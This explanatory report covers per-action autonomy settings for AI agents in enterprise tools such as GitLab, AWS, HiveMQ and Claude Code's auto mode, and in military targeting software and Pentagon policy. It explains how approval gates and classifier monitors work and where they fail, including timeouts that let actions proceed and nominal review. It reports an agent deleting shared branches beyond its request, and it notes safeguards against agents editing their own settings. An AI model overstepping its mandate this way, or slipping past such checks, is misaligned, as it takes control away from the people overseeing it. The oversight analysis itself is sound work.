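# Per-action autonomy settings for AI agents and who decides which steps skip human review

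## How an agent's steps are divided between machine and reviewer

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. For example, an agent handling a complaint about a late parcel can look up the parcel, write to the courier and refund the customer. Companies and armed forces now run such agents, and whoever runs one must decide which actions it can take without approval, which need approval and which are forbidden. Much of the software for running agents lets someone set a separate rule, called an autonomy setting, for each kind of action.

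The settings determine how much of the work a person sees, but not how carefully the person looks at it. A company may require an employee to approve every large payment, and its log may show an approval for each one, even if the employee clicked the button without reading any of them. This is nominal review, in which a rule requires the review and a log records it, but nobody examines the case.

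### Tool calls and gates

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs software tools that can, for example, search a database, send an email or make a payment. A tool call is the model's request, in a fixed format, to run a tool with particular values, such as the refund tool with an order number and an amount. A surrounding program, the harness, reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. A single task may take dozens of cycles.

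The model only requests a payment, and other software executes it, so a check can always go between the request and its execution. A gate is a point where the agent must stop until a person or another program allows the next action. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which every proposed action waits in a queue for a person to approve, reject or change it before the software carries it out. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adds that a written policy does little if the agent still has the technical means to break it.

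Few organisations want a person to review every action, so the harness has to sort them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order. The harness first applies the rules that forbid actions outright, then the rules that let low-risk actions through, and sends whatever is left to a person. Actions that nobody foresaw therefore go to a person by default. Another harness could have the same rules but run every unlisted action without review.

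### A refund agent, step by step

In a hypothetical online shop, an agent handles complaints by reading the customer's ticket, looking up the order, drafting a reply, issuing a refund and, if the customer asks, closing the account. These steps differ in how much harm a mistake does and how easily someone can check or undo the step.

| Step | If the agent gets it wrong | Undoing it | Checking it | Setting |
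|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | It misunderstands the complaint | Read it again | Compare with the ticket | Automatic |
| Look up the order | It opens another customer's record | Look again, though someone's data has leaked into the case | Compare name and order number | Automatic |
| Draft a reply | A bad draft sits in a folder | Edit or delete it | Someone has to read it | Automatic |
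| Issue a refund | The shop loses money | Hard once the money has left | A simple program can compare the amount with the order | Automatic up to $50, approval above |
| Close the account | The customer loses access and order history | Slow, sometimes impossible | Someone has to look at the account and the request | Approval always |

The shop also entirely forbids changing the card or bank account that receives refunds. The $50 threshold is the value at which an action moves from automatic to reviewed. Reavis gives a similar example of an agent that may approve expenses up to $1,000 and must pass larger ones to a person, and notes that limits can also depend on the type of action or the system it affects.

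Drafting a reply and sending it are separate steps here only because the shop has a separate tool for each. If one tool did both, one setting would have to cover both. The way engineers divide actions among tools therefore limits how finely anyone can set the rules.

An autonomy graph shows the agent's workflow as connected steps, with each step's setting written beside it. The phrase is descriptive rather than an established technical term. Unlike a list of permissions, the graph shows that reviewed steps depend on unreviewed ones. For example, a clerk might approve a $200 refund based on an order that the agent looked up without review. If the agent opened the wrong order, the clerk may approve a reasonable refund for somebody else's purchase.

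### What should put a step behind a gate

The table uses three properties. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses five, in a framework for software security that applies fairly well to other work. They are consequence (how bad a mistake would be), reversibility (whether, and how fast, someone can undo it), time (how long the decision can wait, compared with how long a competent reviewer needs), verifiability (whether a check exists that is independent of the model), and adversarial exposure (whether a hostile person can shape what the agent reads). Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important because an error that someone can undo is only a setback.

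A person should approve closing an account, because the harm is considerable, the closure is slow to reverse and nothing is urgent. The small refund is harder to classify. Ghanem would let an action run without review only if it is quickly reversible, low in consequence, easy to verify and out of an adversary's reach. An action that fails one of those conditions may still run under supervision. A $30 refund fails two, because the money is hard to get back and the person who wants it wrote the ticket. Read strictly, the rule would send even this refund to the clerk, provided the clerk has time to review it properly.

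The shop could avoid this by changing the action. It could hold each small refund as "pending" for a day, during which any employee can cancel it. Only the adversarial exposure would then remain, and the refund would qualify for supervised running. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this technique write staging. They distinguish whether someone can undo an action, which depends on the action and its tools, from whether someone must approve it, which is a choice about the workflow. A designer who wants fewer approvals can therefore start by making actions easier to undo.

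The rule gives an order of reasoning, but the shop still has to choose the $50 figure, because Ghanem leaves the meaning of "low" and "high" to whoever is accountable for the system.

### Before, during and after

Human oversight can take place before, during or after an agent's action. A person is "in the loop" if the agent needs their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if they watch it work and can stop it. Someone who reads the records later is doing an audit, and can correct or compensate for an action but not prevent it. In Ghanem's view, most disputes about human oversight are about whether the person should be in the loop or on it.

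For the refund agent, a clerk who clicks "approve" on a $200 refund is in the loop, an employee who glances down the list of pending small refunds is on the loop, and a manager who checks fifty of last week's refunds every Monday is auditing. If the clerk is too busy to pay attention, the customer waits or the clerk approves the refund without reading it. If the employee on the loop is too busy, the refund goes through unchecked. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring the risk of agents in finance, ranks similar arrangements by degree of autonomy. At the lowest degree, every action needs approval. At the second, a person may intervene, but the action goes ahead if nobody does so before a timeout. At the third, a person reviews the collected logs once a day.

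How quickly a decision must be made often determines which arrangement is possible. Ghanem argues that if a decision must come faster than a competent person can review it, a reviewer can no longer approve each action, and the step must either run under supervision or not be automated.

Gates also differ in what triggers them. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which always stops the workflow at a fixed step, from an escalation, where the agent hands over a case because its confidence is low or the input is unclear. Their example is a public body that used an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. The designers considered a checkpoint before each email, but as the classifier became more accurate, they left the checkpoint out of the working system and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. A checkpoint is easy to audit because everyone knows where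 it is. Escalation saves a great deal of reviewing, but mistakes the agent makes with high confidence go out unreviewed.

### Levels of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and computers long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater machines, set out ten levels of automation. They range from the person doing the whole job to the computer doing it without having to tell anyone. Much of the present debate concerns the middle levels. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, at level six it gives the person time to stop it before it acts, and at level seven it acts and then reports.

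A single scale doesn't easily describe a system that does several different things. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The refund agent is highly automated in the first two, because it gathers and interprets the facts of every case by itself, but much less automated in carrying out the action when the refund is large.

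The best-known autonomy scale for AI agents defines each level by the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng and colleagues for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, names five roles. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, and an approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and use an emergency off-switch. The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still need approval before each action, and a weak one may run alone on a simple job.

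Some organisations use such a scale to give each agent one level. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles for this purpose, with stricter controls at higher levels. A single level helps a company sort its agents and decide which to inspect first, but it is a poor guide to what any one agent may do unreviewed. The label "approver" fits the refund agent, but it would fit equally well if the threshold were $5,000, or if accounts closed automatically and only refunds needed a signature. In the essay, the user of an approver-level agent specifies beforehand which actions need approval, so the most important information is in that list, not in the level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has its own five levels, from "hands on" to "mind off", and its middle level also covers both reviewed and unreviewed actions. An action at that level needs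 a person's approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some means of limiting the damage.

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, criticized the military services for spending time and money on defining autonomy levels for whole vehicles. It called this a misreading of Sheridan's work. A mission consists of many functions, some of them running at once, and each can have its own division of work between person and computer, which may change during the mission. Ghanem similarly argues that autonomy in security testing should be decided for each step rather than for the tester as a whole, because generating attacks against an isolated copy of a system and running them against the live system call for different answers.

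*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system in which agents help scientists run large computations. Its overall default is called "approve", but the need for approval depends on the action. The agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's own project without asking, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. The designers added this last rule because a stray write there could change the agent's own permissions.

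### Who may hold the setting

Often one person decides that a step needs a prompt and another person answers it. Ghanem distinguishes the operator, who approves individual actions, the supervisor, who adjusts the limits and watches the agent run, and the accountable owner, who sets the policy and answers for the results. In the shop, the clerk who approves the $200 refund did not choose the $50 limit.

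Several parties could decide which steps skip human review. The company that develops the model has the first influence, because its training affects when the model stops to ask and what it refuses to do. The vendor that builds the harness sets the defaults and decides which of them customers can change. In *PegasusAI Studio*, for instance, users can switch off confirmation for routine commands, but submitting a computation still brings up a prompt. The administrator of the organisation that uses the agent, or the commander in an armed force, could make the next decision. Reavis suggests that greater autonomy should require more senior approval, from a business owner's approval for an agent that asks every time to an executive's signature for one that runs with little supervision. Individual users may also control the setting, and they may have the strongest reason to loosen it, because the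 prompts interrupt them.

The approver may also be another model. The Knight essay defines an agent's user as a person or an AI, and Safin and Balta describe designs that replace a human handler with a second agent, which makes errors harder to trace to anyone. Suppose the shop has a second model check refunds above $50, approve the ordinary ones and pass only the unusual ones to the clerk. The threshold is still $50 and every refund above it still needs approval, but the second model now determines how many of them a person sees.

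## What enterprise tools let operators set, and who holds the setting

Product documentation is the most direct public evidence of who can change an autonomy setting. It lists the available settings, who can change them and the defaults. It doesn't show which settings customers have chosen, and a company could buy a tool with careful controls and set them all to the most permissive option.

Five tools give a fair idea of the range. GitLab hosts software projects, and its agents read and change them. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells components for building agents and publishes advice on how to do it. HiveMQ connects industrial machines, and its agents can adjust or stop them. Agent Control Plane governs what agents may do to computing clusters. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software.

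### How the tools sort actions

The simplest scheme is a list of tools with a rule for each. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the manual for a feature still in beta, describes one that groups tools by whether they read, write or delete. An administrator sets each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny", and the rule can differ by the user's role. "Always Ask" stops the agent until the user clicks "Approve" or "Reject", and "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent. Because each rule covers a whole tool, the online shop would need separate tools for refunds below and above $50.

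AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agent actions into three tiers by their consequences. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator receives a notice, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. Customers write these tiers as policies in Cedar, a language for access rules, and a gateway between the agent and its tools enforces them.

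A companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter. It lets only read-only operations run without review and requires one reviewer even for a low-risk change. An agent correcting a customer's address might need no approval under the first page but would need it under the second. The second page also advises against letting a language model decide an action's risk tier if the model has read the same untrusted material as the agent, because hostile text could cause it to label the action "low-risk" wrongly. AWS wants fixed rules to determine the final tier.

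HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* has three "lanes", called autonomous, supervised and controlled. An operator can assign a lane to the whole agent, to one stage of its work or to a single action. The lane can also depend on the agent's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that its language model produces along with its plan. In HiveMQ's sample configuration, an action stays in the autonomous lane only if confidence is at least 0.95. Because this rule escalates only low-confidence actions, mistakes made with high confidence can still go through without human review.

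The fifth scheme uses the agent's track record. In Agent Control Plane's *Agent Graduation Ladder*, a new agent can only submit requests, which an engineer grades as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Its accuracy is the number graded correct plus half the number graded partly correct, divided by the total graded. To rise a level, the agent needs high enough accuracy over its last 50 grades and enough executed actions. An administrator can change the default thresholds.

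| Level | Accuracy needed | Executed actions needed | What happens to a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | None | None | An engineer grades it, but it never runs |
| Advisor | 70% | None | It runs if a person approves |
| Supervised | 85% | 20 | It runs if a person approves |
| Trusted | 92% | 50 | It runs if it passes an automatic policy check |
| Autonomous | 97% | 100 | It runs if it passes an automatic policy check |

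The documentation describes a hypothetical agent that asks for more machines when a cluster is full. Of its first ten requests, seven are correct, two are partly correct and one is wrong, which gives it a score of 80% and makes it an Advisor. It later reaches Trusted, until an update to its model lowers its recent accuracy to 82%. The software then sends its requests back to a person for approval.

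Agent Control Plane records who approves an action separately from who grades it. An on-call engineer may approve a change because the cluster is full, and a colleague may decide later whether the agent identified the reason correctly. This keeps hasty approvals from affecting the accuracy score, although every approved action that runs still adds to the count required for promotion. Hasty grading is a bigger problem because an engineer who marks requests "correct" without checking them promotes the agent directly.

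The ladder also depends on engineers continuing to grade the agent's work after it no longer needs approval. The software counts the last 50 grades however old they are, so if grading stops, a Trusted agent keeps its level based on old work. Fifty grades is also a small sample. An agent with 46 correct answers out of 50 meets the accuracy requirement for Trusted, but its long-run accuracy could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%.

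### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code combines rules for particular actions with a general mode for everything else. A rule can allow a command, deny it or make Claude Code ask the user first. The harness, not the model, applies the rules, so instructions in a prompt do not change them, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The bypassPermissions mode skips almost every check, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines.

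In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, takes over most of the user's approvals. An action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code looks for a matching rule. A deny rule stops the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule usually lets it run.
2. If no rule matches, reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead without review. Edits to sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, do not.
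3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which allows or blocks it.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task.

According to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits inside the project skip the classifier because developers keep a history of their files and can inspect or reverse changes later. For these edits, auto mode replaces approval beforehand with an audit afterward, which happens only if somebody reads the history.

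According to the March article, the classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. The model reasons at length about whether to allow the action only if the first pass flags it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier, and the other material because it might contain hostile instructions. These exclusions partly address the concern in AWS's guidance about exposing the judge to untrusted text, though a model still makes the decision. However, if the agent proposes to cancel a particular job, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

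The main difficulty is deciding what the user has authorised. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a software project. The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion was hard to undo. The default rules also block releasing software to live systems, mass-deleting cloud storage and merging code changes that no person has approved.

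A user can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but only with a specific instruction. According to the current documentation, saying "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) does not lift the block, but naming the branch can lift it for that one action. A user can also add a restriction, such as "don't push". The classifier finds these restrictions by rereading the conversation each time, so one can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

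Auto mode can be stricter than Manual mode, depending on the rules a developer has already written. A developer who is tired of prompts may have written a rule that allows any Python command, and a Python program can do almost anything. In Manual mode, these commands run with no review. Auto mode suspends rules this broad and sends the commands to the classifier.

### When nobody has chosen a rule, or nobody answers

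An action can run without anyone having considered it if nobody has set a rule and the default allows it, or if a reviewer doesn't respond before a timeout and the tool is set to proceed.

| Tool | Nobody has set a rule | Nobody answers a request |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Reading runs, writing and deleting need approval | The agent stays paused |
| AWS guidance | The customer has to write the rules | A second reviewer gets the request, or a safe fallback applies, usually a block |
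| HiveMQ | Every action runs | The action runs after five minutes |
| Agent Control Plane | A new agent's requests never run | An action that needs approval does not run |
| Claude Code | Interactive sessions start in auto mode | A prompt waits for the user; if the classifier gives no verdict, the action does not run |

GitLab's documentation is inconsistent about the default approval setting. Its table requires approval for writing and deleting, but the text below says that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow". That sentence may refer only to tools that GitLab has not classified. Administrators who rely on the default may want to test it. The documentation is clear that if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent receives no tools.

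By contrast, a new HiveMQ agent asks for no approval by default. If an operator adds an approval request and nobody responds within five minutes, the agent acts "as if a person approved it", unless the operator has also changed a second setting to cancel or skip the action. The manual is ambiguous about whether this applies to the controlled lane, the strictest. It describes actions in that lane as running only after explicit approval, but the general fallback covers every lane and continues by default. HiveMQ advises operators to set rejection explicitly for controlled actions, and they probably should not assume that choosing the lane is enough.

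According to HiveMQ's manual, a factory may run overnight with nobody available to answer an agent's approval requests, and a new request may arrive before the last one has expired. HiveMQ suggests sending notifications to someone on call or running the agent only when staff are present. It also suggests letting an action run after a short timeout, but only if the action can tolerate this. At night, if nobody is there to respond, the action runs without human review.

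Blocking an action can also be unsafe. One of HiveMQ's examples is an emergency stop for a production line that has failed its quality checks. The agent needs approval to stop the line, and if nobody answers within ten minutes, the software rejects the request and the line keeps running. Waiting does little harm for most actions in the shop, such as closing an account, but it may be harmful when the action is an emergency stop. The designer has to decide whether an unnecessary stop is worse than a missed one before knowing what the emergency is.

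If the classifier model's answer doesn't arrive or makes no sense, Claude Code does not run the action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and customers cannot change these limits. If a scripted run has no user to ask, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent continues with the rest of its work.

How much a reviewer's answer means depends partly on what the reviewer sees. A clerk who sees only "refund $200", for example, can check little more than the amount. GitLab's approval card shows the tool's name, a description of the action and two buttons. AWS says that showing only the proposed action turns review "into a formality", and recommends adding the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences.

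### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator had to approve it before use. According to Anthropic's own instructions, however, developers could turn it on in the terminal with a command, and administrators could disable it. In the desktop app, it was off until someone enabled it in the organisation's settings.

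Auto mode left preview on 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic argued that users approved nearly every prompt and that, in the company's tests, the classifier stopped more dangerous commands than people did. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some saw a one-time prompt inviting them to switch.

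Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through a cloud provider or directly through Anthropic's API, still had to opt in to auto mode. Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change and planned to make auto mode their default within about a month. An earlier copy of Anthropic's documentation, from after the August change, shows these customers' sessions still starting in Manual mode.

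That exception has since ended. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and with every provider. The version was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described auto mode as the default. An enterprise developer with an up-to-date copy now starts in auto mode unless the developer or the employer has chosen another mode or the session's model does not support auto mode. Scripted runs still start in Manual.

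A note Anthropic added on 22 October to its August announcement seems to contradict this. In it, Anthropic promises to email Enterprise administrators before auto mode becomes the default for their organisations. But the note is about extending auto mode to most of Anthropic's Claude apps, so it probably does not cover Claude Code in the terminal, whose current documentation is explicit on this point.

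In March, developers who wanted fewer approval prompts had to opt in to auto mode. Auto mode is now the default, so a developer or administrator who wants the prompts has to opt out. An enterprise that never made a decision about auto mode got the new default by installing an update.

### When administrator and user disagree

In GitLab, the owner of a group of projects sets rules for all of them, and the people who run a single project can only keep or tighten those rules. If the group requires approval before an agent deletes something, a project may forbid the deletion but cannot make it automatic. The user who answers the approval prompt cannot control whether it appears.

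Agent Control Plane lets the administrator set a ceiling on agents' autonomy for each resource. An agent with a Trusted record still needs a person's approval to change a cluster if the cluster's ceiling is Supervised. In the documentation's example, the administrator reviews six months of history before raising the ceiling and also excludes one sensitive file from automatic changes. Only a cluster administrator can make that change.

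In HiveMQ, the most specific rule applies, even if it is looser than the general one. An operator can put the whole agent in the controlled lane and then exempt one action so that it runs without approval. This is convenient when one person configures the agent, but it would be a weak way to enforce a company's policy. Anyone who can edit the agent can add an exemption, and the manual describes no higher level that would override it.

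Claude Code has separate settings for the mode sessions start in and the modes developers are allowed to use. An administrator can use managed settings, which apply to a whole organisation, to make sessions start in Manual mode. This default is only a recommendation, though an administrator could easily mistake it for a requirement. Developers can still switch to auto mode with a keyboard shortcut, or start in it by adding an option to the launch command. To prevent this, the administrator has to disable auto mode with a separate setting. Another setting disables bypassPermissions. A deny rule applies in every mode.

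According to the same documentation, a shared project's files can set Claude Code to start in Manual mode, for example, but a setting to start in auto mode or bypassPermissions has no effect. Otherwise, opening somebody else's project could switch off the permission prompts.

A few accounts describe what customers have set. According to Anthropic, the healthcare technology company Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) spoke to engineers at Garner and two other companies. Evan Magnussen, who manages Garner's engineering platform, had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous driving company Nuro, switched back to manual approval when Claude Code reviewed colleagues' work on his behalf. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, a business software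 company, checked each command himself when working on live infrastructure.

The seller chose and published these customer stories, so they are weak evidence of how most companies use the product. The three experienced users all kept control of actions that affect other people or live systems, which fits the frameworks' emphasis on consequences and reversibility. Zhou and Kunsman, however, did so by changing modes themselves. They could stop doing this on a busy day, and nothing in the accounts suggests that a company rule would prevent it.

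### Who checks a change to the settings

Making a reviewed action automatic can matter more than any single approval, because it removes review from every later case. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* treats an increase in autonomy as a high-risk change that should pass automated tests and then get approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. A minor change to a prompt's wording needs only the tests. AWS also recommends practising how to reverse a change. All this is advice, and the customer has to build the process.

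The other tools place fewer controls on changes to these settings. GitLab restricts who may edit a rule, but its instructions end with "Save changes", with no confirmation by a second person. In Agent Control Plane, only administrators can set the ceiling, but promotions below it happen automatically. HiveMQ can keep an audit trail, but an operator has to enable it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that a team using Claude Code can store shared settings alongside its code. The team could then review changes to those settings as it reviews any other change, but according to the same page, each developer can also customise their own settings.

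When Claude Code asks a developer to approve a shell command in Manual mode, one of the possible answers is "Yes, and switch to auto mode". This lets the developer approve the command and stop reviewing most later ones. Prompts that come from an explicit ask rule don't include this answer, because they would still appear in auto mode.

AWS discusses a narrower version of the same choice, in which a reviewer approves a type of operation once and later cases run without further approval. It accepts this for routine work if the permission covers a specific command or resource and someone can revoke it, but advises against permissions that cover every operation of a given type. The reviewer is approving actions they have not yet seen, which may be reasonable for running a project's tests but is much less so for deleting its data.

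An agent might try to change its own settings. Claude Code treats its configuration files as protected, and a user's allow rule cannot approve edits to them in advance. Auto mode's classifier also blocks attempts to send keystrokes to Claude Code to operate its controls.

The vendor can also change the defaults. In March, Anthropic's article listed pushing code directly to "main", usually the shared version that everyone builds on, among the actions auto mode blocked by default. According to the current documentation, the agent can push to any branch of the project it is working on, including the default one. The classifier still checks the content of the push, and the server may have its own protections. But a company that wants a person to approve these pushes now has to add a rule, even if it hasn't changed its settings since March.

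## What defense software and rules leave to the commander

Armed forces also use software that runs some steps on its own and leaves others to a person, but much less of its documentation is public. Anyone can read what Claude Code does when nobody has set a rule, whereas the public evidence on targeting software consists mostly of demonstrations, vendors' remarks to journalists and Pentagon policies.

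### From detection to strike in Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for intelligence and targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the data company Palantir builds it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, draws on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. It describes roughly these steps:

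| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other feeds on one map | Moves between the feeds |
| Find objects | Draws a yellow box around possible targets | Checks the labels |
| Choose a target | Shows friendly forces and civilian populations nearby | Selects a detected target |
| Choose a weapon | Proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons | Compares time to strike, distance and fuel, and picks one |
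| Strike | Sends the order from the same screen | Gives the order |
| Assess the result | Shows the sensor feeds | Watches the effects |

The demonstrations show a person checking labels, selecting the target and ordering the strike, but not whether the software would stop without that person or who could remove any requirement for one.

Much of the time saved comes before anyone selects a target. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that going from identifying a target to striking it once took eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Language models can now look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An anonymous intelligence official estimated that these models make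 targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people from the army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a highly regarded Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. If the two cells did the same amount of work, the newer one did about a hundred times as much per person.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates and no measure of how carefully people check the labels. Analysts who no longer spend their day collecting data could examine each target for longer, or their commander could use the time to strike more targets. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. At least some of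 the saved time therefore seems to have gone into striking more targets.

### Who can change how much the software does

Palantir says the military customer decides how much to automate. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports on the defense publisher Janes's conversations with the company in May 2026. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defense work in Britain, said a person remains in the loop but the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military", within the law. Janes understood that parts of the platform can be automated to the point where an operator approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon.

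In one example, the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot, who is the last human check, only has to release the missile. If the cockpit shows little more than the target data the platform sent, the pilot can judge whether the shot is possible but not whether the target is the right one. That judgment would rest with whoever approved the target earlier, who in trials was a soldier on the ground with a phone or tablet.

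Scale AI, another American supplier, proposed in January 2026 that the degree of delegation depend on the type of mission. Both companies sell to armed forces, so their accounts are evidence of what they offer but only weak evidence of what any military has switched on. The companies also have a commercial reason to stress both flexibility and human control.

A vendor may want to keep some control. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions under terms that restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded in 2026 that Anthropic drop these restrictions and allow "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The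 Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes an order to make vendors in general accept the "any lawful use" terms.

The Pentagon has also reduced its dependence on any one supplier. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

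Trump went further in June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent surprises like the change to Claude Code's default, but it would also stop a vendor from tightening a setting it thinks is dangerous without approval. If the policy works as intended, the limits on military autonomy will come from law and the Pentagon's own rules.

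### Settings for the Pentagon's programmers

The Department of Defense's most detailed public guidance on autonomy settings, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, is for teams that write software. It warns that if nobody defines an agent's autonomy, "it defaults to whatever the tool does by default". The guidance tells teams to choose one of six levels for each task, and a programmer may use several levels in one session.

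| Level | What the agent may do | Example of recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give advice | Exploring unfamiliar code |
| 1 | Draft text or code that a person applies | Analysing security weaknesses (level 1 or 2) |
| 2 | Propose a specific change for approval | Writing documentation |
| 3 | Run commands in a closed-off environment | Running automated tests |
| 4 | Submit a finished change, which a person must merge | Routine updates to software components |
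| 5 | Merge or release changes itself | Not recommended for most teams |

The right level also depends on how sensitive the data is. Teams that handle information more sensitive than the lowest listed category should start at level 0 or 1 until they have tested their controls. The recommendations are not entirely consistent. One table puts test generation at level 1 or 2, while another puts it at 2 or 3 when it runs automatically after a programmer submits a change. A working group is still revising the scale.

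A companion guide, the Department of Defense's *Navigating the AI Autonomy Continuum*, applies the same idea to whole workflows. A mature team might let several agents coordinate its releases while keeping a person in control of every change to login or encryption code. The guide rejects the idea that a team should progress towards the most autonomous arrangement. Its warning signs include "Review Fatigue", in which oversight worsens through volume or repetition, and "Pattern Drift", in which autonomy gradually expands beyond what the team intended.

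The workflow guidance makes whoever approves an agent's work accountable for it. It warns that people who can't keep up with the agents' output provide "compliance theater, not assurance", and recommends tracking how much of the output people review. For teams of agents, it drops the review of each action. In its example, a technical lead sets a goal, several agents write and test the software, and the lead decides one security question and approves the result.

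These guides are advice, but a newer instruction is binding. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that since 8 September 2026 the instruction has required a person to review and approve every AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. Developers remain accountable for code they produce with AI. The instruction and the guides cover how the Pentagon makes software, including software for weapons, but not what that software may do in combat.

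### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense's 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

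The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon may build and use such weapons if they pass the required reviews. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". With an autonomous weapon, human judgment may come mainly at the start, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use it.

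Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026, one told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require a person to approve every attack beforehand, so the statement is true only in the looser sense that a person decides to activate the weapon.

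The directive does set conditions for that decision. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. The controls must show trained operators which actions they perform, which the machine performs, and how to switch functions off. The weapon also needs realistic testing, including against an enemy's attempts to fool it.

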